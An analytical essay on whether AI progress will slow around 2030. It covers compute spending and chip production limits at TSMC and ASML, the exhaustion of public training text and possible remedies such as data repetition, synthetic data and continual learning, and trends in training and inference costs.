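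The Abilene system costs $22 to $28 billion. If costs keep rising 2.35 times a year, a training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion just about possible, but he thinks companies could pay $770 billion only if AI had become far more useful by then. If spending stays at the 2028 level, growth in computing power falls to 1.4 times a year, all of it from cheaper computation.

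Between 2022 and 2028, computing power would have grown about 2,000-fold. The table shows how long another 2,000-fold increase would take after that. The rate of 2.5 is the growth rate of AI computing capacity sales since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and the rate of 1.56 comes from a reply to Nesov.

| Growth per year | What it assumes | Time for another 2,000-fold increase | Reached around |
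|---|---|---|---|
| 3.55 times | Spending keeps rising as before | 6 years | 2034 |
| 2.5 times | Recent growth in chip sales continues | 8 years | 2036 |
| 1.56 times | Chip production grows 30% a year and chips improve 20% | 17 years | 2045 |
| 1.4 times | Only price-performance improves | 23 years | 2050 |

Several commenters thought Nesov had exaggerated the slowdown. One said that Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink if demand stopped growing, making data centres 30% to 60% cheaper. Nesov replied that this could save at most 2.8 years. If the price drop came before 2029, it would speed up growth this decade and make the later slowdown look sharper.

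The commenter who suggested 1.56 argued from the number of chips that factories can make, and expected production to keep growing even if investment slowed. Nesov partly agreed. The largest technology companies now invest three to four times as much per year, after inflation, as the biggest projects of the dot-com boom cost around 2000. If the leading AI companies of 2050 can spend three times as much as those of the late 2020s, the second 2,000-fold increase arrives around 2045, which is what 1.56 gives. But Nesov thinks investment would probably crash in the early 2030s and then grow faster from a lower level.

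Growth could also be slower than 1.4. Another commenter noted that chipmakers pay for research out of their sales, so price-performance might improve more slowly once sales stopped rising. Nesov answered that price-performance has kept improving for decades even though nobody could predict which technique would sustain it. All of this assumes that AI has no transformative commercial success by about 2029. Nesov doesn't particularly expect that outcome, but he can't rule it out.

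### How many chips TSMC and ASML can make

For several years AI companies could buy far more chips without TSMC having to expand much. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that the roughly two million H100s expected that year would take only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips. Phones and other products used most of TSMC's advanced capacity, which AI chips could take over. 80,000 Hours put AI's share of the most advanced capacity at about half by October 2026. Once that share doubles, AI chip production could grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories.

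At recent rates, that is less than two years away. One of Nesov's commenters estimated that the same area of chip becomes about 1.35 times as powerful each year. If sales of AI computing capacity keep growing 2.5 times a year, the chip area needed for it must grow about 1.85 times a year. Even if TSMC expanded its advanced capacity by 20% a year, AI would need all of it by the middle of 2028.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identify advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than processors, as the main bottlenecks in 2025, which matches the 2024 study's forecast. These limits can ease within a year or two as companies add packaging lines and switch memory production to AI. A shortage of chip factories lasts longer because a new one takes four to five years to build.

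The factories also need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours says that from 2029, even at full capacity, ASML might make only enough machines for chip production to grow 20% a year. It bases this estimate on remarks by the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel and a forecast by the AI Futures Project. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by a factor of 1.56 a year, the same rate that Nesov's commenter reached by splitting the growth differently.

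TSMC's record suggests that 20% is about right. From 2014 to 2023, its capital spending grew by about 15% a year and its wafer capacity by 8%. Epoch AI used that relationship in a 2024 study to estimate that total capacity could grow 27% a year if TSMC raised its spending by 50% every year. For the most advanced wafers, it assumed growth of only 5% to 20% a year.

TSMC's capital spending over the past five years totaled only about $150 billion, so the company could spend much more if AI companies earned trillions of dollars. But ASML's machines take 12 to 18 months to deliver, and a factory that TSMC decides to build in 2028 would reach full production around 2032 or 2033. High demand could therefore speed up growth in the mid-2030s without preventing a slowdown around 2030.

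### Computing power and spending in late 2026

None of this has visibly slowed the leading companies yet. *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing quadruples each year and OpenAI's triples. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or more than tripled each year.

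The AI computing capacity added each quarter across the industry grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which didn't appear in Nvidia's sales figures up to July 2026. An older Epoch AI estimate puts growth at a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, but it covers the total stock of computing capacity and includes the surge of 2023. If new sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, growth in the total will gradually fall to the same rate.

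For now, OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole because they still use a fairly small share of the world's AI chips, about 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. Their share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Competition for chips from Google, Meta and others would force them to slow down sooner.

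After that, the leading companies could keep growing their computing power fourfold only if the whole industry did. Epoch AI calculates that annual capital spending would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Just doubling each year would raise it from about $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of today's world economic output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

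Spending plans are large but fall well short of that. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the capital spending of the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, at nearly $700 billion for 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives $156 billion for the first quarter, up from $141 billion in the previous one, and a projection of more than $1 trillion for 2027. If spending is only just above $1 trillion, it will grow by about 45% in 2027, compared with around 70% in recent years. OpenAI's internal forecasts also imply slightly slower growth in its data-centre power, to about 2.5 times a year until the end of 2027, after it tripled in both 2024 and 2025.

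The data are consistent with a slowdown around 2030 but can't confirm one. The leading companies are still growing quickly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and their growth would look much the same until shortly before they could no longer increase that share.

### What could keep growth high or cut it short

Rising AI revenue is the factor most likely to keep computing power growing quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. 80,000 Hours estimates that, on current trends, AI revenue could reach trillions of dollars within one to three years. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could do even a modest share of their work would justify trillions in investment.

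Demand for AI computing power already exceeds supply. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens AI companies can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. Electricity makes up such a small part of the cost of running AI that 80,000 Hours thinks companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it, which would make it worth building power plants that are now too expensive.

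A fall in investment could end the growth just as quickly. Capital spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction, so they can't keep increasing it for long without more revenue or debt. If AI revenue disappointed for a year or two, lenders might also doubt guarantees like Broadcom's, because suppliers would lose sales just as their customers stopped paying.

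A war over Taiwan would directly reduce the supply of chips, because TSMC makes all of the world's leading AI chips, most of them on the island. In February 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%. 80,000 Hours expects that an invasion would destroy most of TSMC's factories and that restarting production elsewhere would take a couple of years. Companies could still use the chips they already had, and governments might respond by spending far more on AI.

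The world's total computing power would keep growing even if investment stopped rising, unless something destroyed existing chips. After a year in which the total tripled, two thirds of capacity is new. If companies then spent the same amount each year, got 35% more computing power per dollar each year, and retired no old chips, the total would grow by 90% in the first year, 64% in the second and 53% in the third.

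## The data constraint and the breakthroughs that could relieve it

A developer with more computing power also needs more data to make good use of it. Most of that data has been public text, which grows far more slowly than computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while the computation used for pretraining quadruples. Developers can get around a data shortage in several ways, some of which already work in the largest models, while others have only worked in very small ones.

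### Why larger models need more data

Researchers judge pretraining by a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text that it didn't see in training. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues published a formula for the loss, now called the Chinchilla law. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain its three terms:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

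N is the number of parameters (essentially the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the prediction error that would remain even with a perfect model, because language is not fully predictable. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited data. A larger model reduces only the second term, so adding parameters eventually helps very little unless the developer also adds data.

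For a given amount of computation, the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and token, so with N = D/20:

training compute = 6 × N × D = 0.3 × D²

If training compute quadruples, the developer should therefore double both the parameters and the data. The largest run that Epoch AI considered technically possible by 2030, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would need about 820 trillion tokens.

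Sparse models, which save computation by using only some of their parameters for each token, need even more data. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* cites measurements from January 2025 showing that they need about three times as much data per active parameter as an ordinary model when one parameter in 8 is active, and six times as much when one in 32 is. Meta had also found that 40 tokens per parameter worked best for Llama 3, not 20. Multiplying 40 by six gives 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, and one trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion.

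A recent model fits this argument. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and its developer trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to ForkLog. This works out to over 650 tokens per active parameter. For the same training compute, the Chinchilla ratio implies about 6 trillion tokens and Nesov's about 19 trillion. The developer probably chose to go beyond Nesov's figure, since developers often train a smaller model on more tokens than such ratios imply because smaller models are cheaper to run.

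### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the usable stock of public human-written text was equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens. The estimate started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages with some 7,000 bytes of text each. At roughly four bytes per token, and allowing for uncertainty in each figure, this gave 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web (95% interval 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion).

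Much of this text is too low in quality to be useful. Based on filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it after removing duplicates. They adjusted the total upwards because developers can train on the same text more than once. The largest datasets had about 10 trillion tokens at the time and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. If that growth continued, developers would use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. If they trained models at five times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, they would use it up about a year earlier.

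The median still looks reasonable. Another Epoch AI estimate is that language datasets grow 3.7-fold each year. Starting from DeepSeek V4's 32 trillion tokens in April 2026, datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens around the beginning of 2028 at that rate, or towards the end of 2028 at the slower rate.

Published figures give mixed evidence on whether training datasets are still growing. DeepSeek's V3 used 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Kili Technology, and its V4 used more than twice as many. But Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had already used 36 and 40 trillion in spring 2025, so the largest known datasets hardly grew over the following year. Companies such as OpenAI and Google often keep the size of their datasets secret.

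Developers will also run out of new text before usable text, because the 300 trillion includes repetition. Between 10% and 40% of 510 trillion tokens is 51 to 204 trillion. DeepSeek V4's dataset already equals between a sixth and almost two thirds of that, although some of it may come from outside the public web.

### Repeating data

The simplest response is to train on the same text several times, and one to four passes were already typical when Villalobos and colleagues made their estimate. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as new text. They described the declining value of later passes like this:

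effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and R* is a constant estimated from experiments. For the first few passes, the result is close to U × (1 + R), as if every token were new. After many passes, it levels off at U × (1 + R*).

Extra passes can do harm, because a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text. The formula doesn't account for this harm, and Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of the runs in which it occurred before fitting the formula.

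Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 passes over the data. Repetition did more damage in larger models and with less unique text. The simplest version of their formula counts repeated tokens as new ones but adds a penalty to the loss proportional to R × N/U. This changes how a developer should divide computing power between model size and passes. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best choice under the 2023 formula was a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes. Under the new formula it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model predicted text better.

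*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of the value of repeated data relative to new data. In models of the same size, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four to five passes with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes with 300 tokens per parameter.

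For developers who have used nearly all public text, the most important result is that larger models did best with fewer passes over a dataset of the same size. The best number fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. Beyond a certain point, extra computation made the predictions worse, whether the researchers used it for a larger model or for more passes. With 500 million unique tokens, their formula puts that point at 164 million parameters and about five passes.

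Researchers disagree about how this will carry over to the largest models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that repeated tokens lose value when a model has more data per parameter, the opposite of what Chai and Xiong measured. Qin and colleagues inferred the value from a fitted formula, a method that Chai and Xiong showed is unreliable because small errors in the loss greatly change the result. Chai and Xiong read the value directly from their experiments. Their method looks sounder, but neither study tested a model with more than about 2 billion parameters.

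A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* raised another doubt, arguing that a dataset of tens of trillions of tokens already contains the same ideas many times in different words, so repeating it may add less than repeating a small one. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, but for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model.

### Synthetic data

AI models can produce far more text than people do. By 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or more than 36 trillion a year. But this text contains mostly what the models have already learned, including their mistakes.

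Models can get worse when developers repeatedly train them on the output of earlier models. Each generation loses some of the variety of human writing, and its text becomes less realistic. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies that found this degradation, and others that reduced it by mixing synthetic data with human text or making the synthetic data more diverse. The risk is therefore greatest for a developer that has run out of human text and replaces it entirely with synthetic data.

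Synthetic data works best when a computer can check it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and the rules determined who had won. AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic examples alone. There is no comparable check for an essay or a business plan, so a model's errors can pass into the training data unnoticed.

Rephrasing avoids part of this problem by starting from human text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) took 200 million tokens of web text and had a language model rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopaedia. They then trained a 300-million-parameter model on the originals and the rewrites together. It predicted ordinary web text as well as a model trained on 1.48 times as much real data. More rewrites would probably not have helped much, because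 the gain had levelled off by the 32nd.

They did better by combining each document and its additions into one very long text. Joining the rephrased versions raised the gain to 1.64. Inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next raised it to 1.80, and this gain was still growing.

But the synthetic text came from Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on vastly more than 200 million tokens. Some of the improvement may come from knowledge Llama already had. The researchers don't think this explains all of it, but a company training the world's most capable model has no better model to generate its training text.

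Qin and colleagues are more pessimistic. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to paraphrase the training data, and found that training on the paraphrases beat repeating the original data only for small models. Extrapolating from models of up to 600 million parameters, they expect paraphrasing to be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. In Kim and colleagues' tests, however, more capable models benefited more. The quality of the paraphrases could explain the difference, since Kim and colleagues used a much larger model to write them.

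### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't require new human text, because the model produces its own training material by attempting problems. It already works at scale and accounts for much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming.

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only brings out those it acquired in pretraining. If it only brings out existing abilities, the gains will end once developers have fully exploited them, and further progress will again depend on pretraining data.

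Nesov argued for the second view in *Slowdown After 2028*, published in 2025. Researchers had matched much of the effect of reinforcement learning by training a model on only 1,000 examples of good reasoning, which seems too few to teach it many new skills. Another group gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them at somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. More training didn't raise the number of attempts needed to overtake and sometimes lowered it.

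Such results can hide a large practical gain. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 400 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90%, both models still count as able to solve the problem when given 400 attempts, but only the trained one is useful to someone who can't check 400 answers.

Pure elicitation is limited because a model that never finds the right answer gives the training program nothing to reinforce. Developers can get past this limit by starting with easier problems, which teach the model enough to begin solving harder ones. AlphaZero progressed this way from random moves to playing better than any human. Nesov accepts that language models might do the same with enough training, but nobody had publicly demonstrated it when he wrote. The experiments he cites used at most 450 training steps.

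The evidence from 2026 favours the view that reinforcement learning can do more than elicit abilities the base model already has. OpenAI claims that an internal model solved more than 100 open mathematical problems, whose solutions can't have been in its training data. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as others, which is hard to explain as a one-time gain from unlocking old abilities. Neither result is conclusive, because the base models have improved too and might occasionally solve the same problems. A proper test would give the base model thousands of attempts at each problem.

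Either way, this training works much less well where the answer can't be checked automatically. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that kind of judgement is difficult to turn into millions of training problems. The results of a medical trial or a business decision may take years to arrive.

### Video, sensor and workplace data

Images and video would add less training data than their file sizes suggest. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the images on the web were equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and the videos to 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the text on the indexed web would roughly quadruple the stock, which would cover only about two more years of growth if the need for data doubles annually. They concluded that this wasn't enough to prevent a shortage.

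Developers already train on visual data at scale. Raschka reports in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by training an earlier text-only model on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens, which enabled it to interpret images. It is less clear whether a trillion tokens of video improve a model's reasoning as much as a trillion tokens of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a study in which training on images and other media helped with text when the two were evenly mixed, but they thought much more research was necessary.

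Video is also harder to learn from. As a commenter on Nesov's article explains, a model predicting the next token of text chooses among tens of thousands of possibilities, while the number of possible next video frames is astronomically larger. Most of the detail, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, isn't worth predicting. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that people and animals predict a simplified representation of what they will see, but it isn't clear how to make a machine do this efficiently.

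Scientific instruments and other sensors could provide much more data. In a 2015 forecast, genome sequencing alone would produce 2 million to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. But a language model may learn very little from most of that. Data from robots and automated laboratories, which can try things and observe the results, would be more relevant. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will need this kind of learning to go beyond what people already know about the world, but they don't estimate how much data it would provide or when.

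Private text is the closest substitute for public text. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, by the same study's estimate. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also seriously violate people's privacy, and no company has access to all of it.

Workplace data, such as internal documents or recordings of how people use their computers, has the same drawbacks, but it could be more useful per token because the web contains many finished reports and programs and very little of the work that went into them. Companies could also pay people to write new text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, which they considered uneconomical for general training. Technology companies now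 spend that much on data centres every year, but text typed nonstop at 40 words a minute would probably not be very good.

### Learning more from the same data

Developers have had little reason to use data efficiently while they could easily get more. Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do if its developer had unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens of text. With standard methods, extra computation soon stopped helping. A 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one because it memorised too much of the text.

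The researchers first increased weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero during training and makes memorising harder. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, performance kept improving as models got larger. They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Each model learned somewhat different things, and three models with 300 million parameters each did better together than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

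They estimated that combining both methods could match the standard approach with 5.17 times less data. This figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models, but the finished system doesn't have to be huge. One small model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the improvement. In a separate test on mathematical text, several models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat a model trained in the usual way on 73 billion.

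The same group's 2026 study of rephrasing shows that rephrasing and averaging work well together, so larger total gains are plausible. Changing the training task may also help. Diffusion language models learn to fill in missing words throughout a passage instead of always predicting the next one. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that diffusion models get much more out of each unique token when developers repeat the data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) predicts that data will be the limiting factor in the long run, with particular shortages of good code, mathematics, medical text and languages other than English.

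These methods haven't been proven at the scale developers would need. DeepSeek V4's dataset is about 160,000 times as large as the one Kim and colleagues mainly used. They expect the savings to persist with more data, but that is a very long extrapolation.

The table shows how many years of growth each gain would cover. If training compute quadruples every year, the need for data doubles every year. If compute grows by only 56% a year, as one of Nesov's commenters expected once chip factories become the limit, the need for data grows by 25% a year.

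| Source of extra data | Possible gain | Years covered if compute grows 4 times a year | Years covered if it grows 1.56 times | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the same text | 4 times | 2 | 6 | Common practice |
| Private posts and messages | 3 times | 1.6 | 5 | Estimate of quantity only |
| Images and video | 4 times | 2 | 6.5 | In use, but value for reasoning unclear |
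| Rephrasing, best version | 1.8 times | 0.8 | 2.6 | Models of 300 million parameters |
| Weight decay and averaging | 5.2 times | 2.4 | 7.4 | Models of up to 1.4 billion parameters |

These years can't simply be added up. The estimate that public text will run out in 2028 already includes repetition, for example, and video may be a poor substitute for text. Still, slower growth in computing power would give developers roughly three times as long to find better methods. The data shortage would remain, because another 2,000-fold increase in training compute, however long it took, would require about 45 times as much data.

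### Continual learning

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't keep learning on the job the way people do. It can use what is in its context window, the text it can consider at one time, and it can write notes for later. Continual learning would let it keep improving from experience. It would also relieve the data constraint differently from the other methods, because each task the model performed would give it new data about the work it has to do.

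Developers could keep training a model's weights, but the model often loses old abilities as it learns new things, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model during further training on long examples of reasoning. Repeating a small set of examples improved the model's reasoning more than adding new ones did, and was better overall after accounting for forgetting. This is encouraging for learning on the job, where a model would have few examples of any one task, but it is far from learning continuously for months.

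Epoch AI uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game that models are unlikely to have learned in training, to test whether they learn from experience. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the section used in the test. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. The models had the rules, could take notes, and had been told that only their last playthroughs would count. Their scores stayed flat over 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert player achieved.

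The models kept repeating the same mistakes. In this game, fatigue uses up the cards a player needs to continue. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few of the available card combinations, even though the choice of combination could double the highest possible score. A guide written by an experienced player helped them reach only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

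Newer models have partly overturned this result. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a model's best score after ten playthroughs with its best score when it gets only two, to measure how much it gains from practice. In July the gain was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two to three. The models still don't change their weights, but they have become better at taking notes and using them.

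The benchmark has its own problems. GPT-6 Astra's scores rose sharply when it learned to exploit one card that avoids much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had used the same trick, but Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure learning more broadly. An outside audit also concluded that the way models had to take notes might hide some of their ability. But giving models 18 playthroughs instead of 10 had little effect. People may need dozens of playthroughs to master the game, so the models seem to stop learning much sooner than people do.

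Results from other tests are also mixed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from unfamiliar game-like environments where a player has to work out what to do. On the levels it completed, GPT-6 Astra generally needed fewer actions than people, which suggests it can learn quickly from a short experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), from An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, describes a test in which models do a series of related tasks, once with access to their earlier experience and once without. Keeping that experience in the context window worked better than using special memory software.

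### Whether AI needs a breakthrough

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI won't automate work broadly until it can learn continually. Employees are often not very useful in their first weeks, and become valuable by learning how their company works, what its customers want and which mistakes to avoid. If a model starts each task without what it learned from earlier ones, better test scores won't make up for this, and employers will still need people who remember earlier work.

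Others expect more pretraining and longer context windows to be enough. A model that could read everything a company had written, including a record of its own earlier work, might learn a job from its context without changing its weights, the way GPT-6 Astra learns a new game. On this view, developers can build such a model by making current methods larger and cheaper, without a new discovery.

Longer contexts alone haven't done much for learning yet. In August, Epoch AI tested five models on its board game in two settings. In one, models had to summarise their experience after 250,000 tokens, and in the other they could keep more than three times as much. Only Claude Fable 5 clearly benefited from the longer context. GPT-5.5 did considerably worse with it, and the other three did slightly worse or about the same.

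A year of work also produces far more text than a model can currently read at once. Even with 250,000 tokens available, models had to summarise several times in a single playthrough, so a few hours of play took roughly half a million tokens or more. At that rate, a working year of 2,000 hours would take at least 250 million tokens, while DeepSeek V4's context window holds one million. People don't remember every detail of their year either, so good notes could make up much of the difference, and the recent results suggest that models' notes are improving.

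Both sides could be partly right, because some kinds of work depend on continual learning more than others. A programmer who gets clear instructions and automatic tests needs less knowledge of the company than a manager does. AI may take over much of the AI research work that is easy to check while it is still a poor substitute for most employees. It could then help find a method of continual learning, which would bring broad automation sooner than Patel's argument suggests. This depends on whether the search for such a method is also easy to check. Short experiments are easy to score, but a researcher might have to wait months to see whether a model had learned a job.

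## The cost constraint and the breakthroughs that could relieve it

Even with enough data, developers have to pay for the computation to train a model, and users have to pay for the computation to run it. The cost of training a leading model is rising, but the price of a fixed level of ability, such as a 75% score on a particular science test, is falling very quickly. The cost of finishing a real task with the best model depends on both the model's price and how much computation it uses, and this cost has risen on several tests. A forecaster who confuses these costs could conclude that AI will soon be almost free, or that nobody will be able to afford it.

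### What training costs

One of the largest training runs that Epoch AI has estimated is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers usually get about 40% of that in practice. On H100s, the run would take about 350 million chip-hours:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁸

At two dollars per chip-hour, that comes to about $700 million, excluding staff, failed experiments and the smaller runs that developers use to test their methods.

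Training costs grow more slowly than training compute because chips get better. A 2024 study by Epoch AI researchers found that the cost of hardware and electricity for a leading training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, if a leading run cost $700 million in 2025, one in 2030 would cost about $56 billion. A developer can spread this cost over all of a model's users, but must also pay to run the model each time someone uses it.

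### Why price estimates disagree

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from 40% to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI compared prices per token between April 2023 and March 2025 and found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) measured the cost of running an entire benchmark, which fell 5- to 10-fold a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) used five benchmarks and found a 13-fold decline a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a price index for the whole market and found the slowest decline, 40% a year.

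| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Price falls each year by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a given benchmark score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Roodman | Lowest cost of reaching a given score | Since 2023 | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Zhu | List price per token for all models, adjusted for ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |

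Reasoning models write much longer answers, so a model can be cheaper per token and still cost more per question. This is one reason Gundlach and colleagues found a slower decline in cost than Epoch AI's earlier study did. They also had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data start a year later, so they may have missed an unusually fast early fall.

The estimated price decline also depends on which models are included. Gundlach and colleagues left out of their main estimate any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. When they included every model, the decline was almost half as fast. The rate varied even more with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

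Zhu measured prices more broadly, much as a statistics office measures inflation. His index covers models of all abilities and adjusts their list prices for capability, using scores from many benchmarks. The price per token of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the index's fall came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price. Half of the total fall happened in two months, February and September 2025, and the index didn't fall at all between January and July 2026.

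Zhu's result depends heavily on how he measures ability. When he removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the estimated price decline became much smaller under two of his three methods, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. His data don't establish that the cost of a completed task has fallen, but they can't rule it out either, because his token counts come from a single measurement that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis made in summer 2026, and he had to apply them to earlier months.

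The cost of reaching a fixed score is the most useful of these measures for forecasting when an existing ability will become affordable. It can fall very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*. That is a 750-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year.

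But such rates don't last. The Turkish newspaper also reports that the decline in Roodman's data slows from 66% a quarter at first to 32% after two years, or from 75-fold a year to slightly less than fivefold. A forecast that applied the 13-fold average for ten years would almost certainly be too optimistic.

### Whether running costs will hold AI back

The best models have become more expensive to run, even as older abilities have become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running leading models on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending.

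Companies are noticing how much AI costs. According to IMD, a Swiss business school, Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 of its engineers adopted a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per person per month. At those rates, the agent would cost $30 million to $120 million a year for 5,000 users.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that time-horizon charts leave out what each task costs. If an agent can do longer tasks only by using disproportionately more computation, it may become more expensive than a person before it becomes useful for long projects.

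Ord connects this to developers' current use of reinforcement learning, which helps partly by teaching a model to make good use of longer answers. Developers then have to spend more on running the model to get the benefit. He also thinks the training itself brings poor returns. OpenAI's chart for o1 showed that using 100 times as much computation to answer questions raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. By Ord's calculation, matching the larger gain would require another hundredfold increase, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning in total.

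Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that new abilities can be expensive at first but doubts that they will stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. A valuable task that initially cost $50,000 to do with AI would cost $500 after two years if the cost fell tenfold each year, or $2,000 if it fell fivefold.

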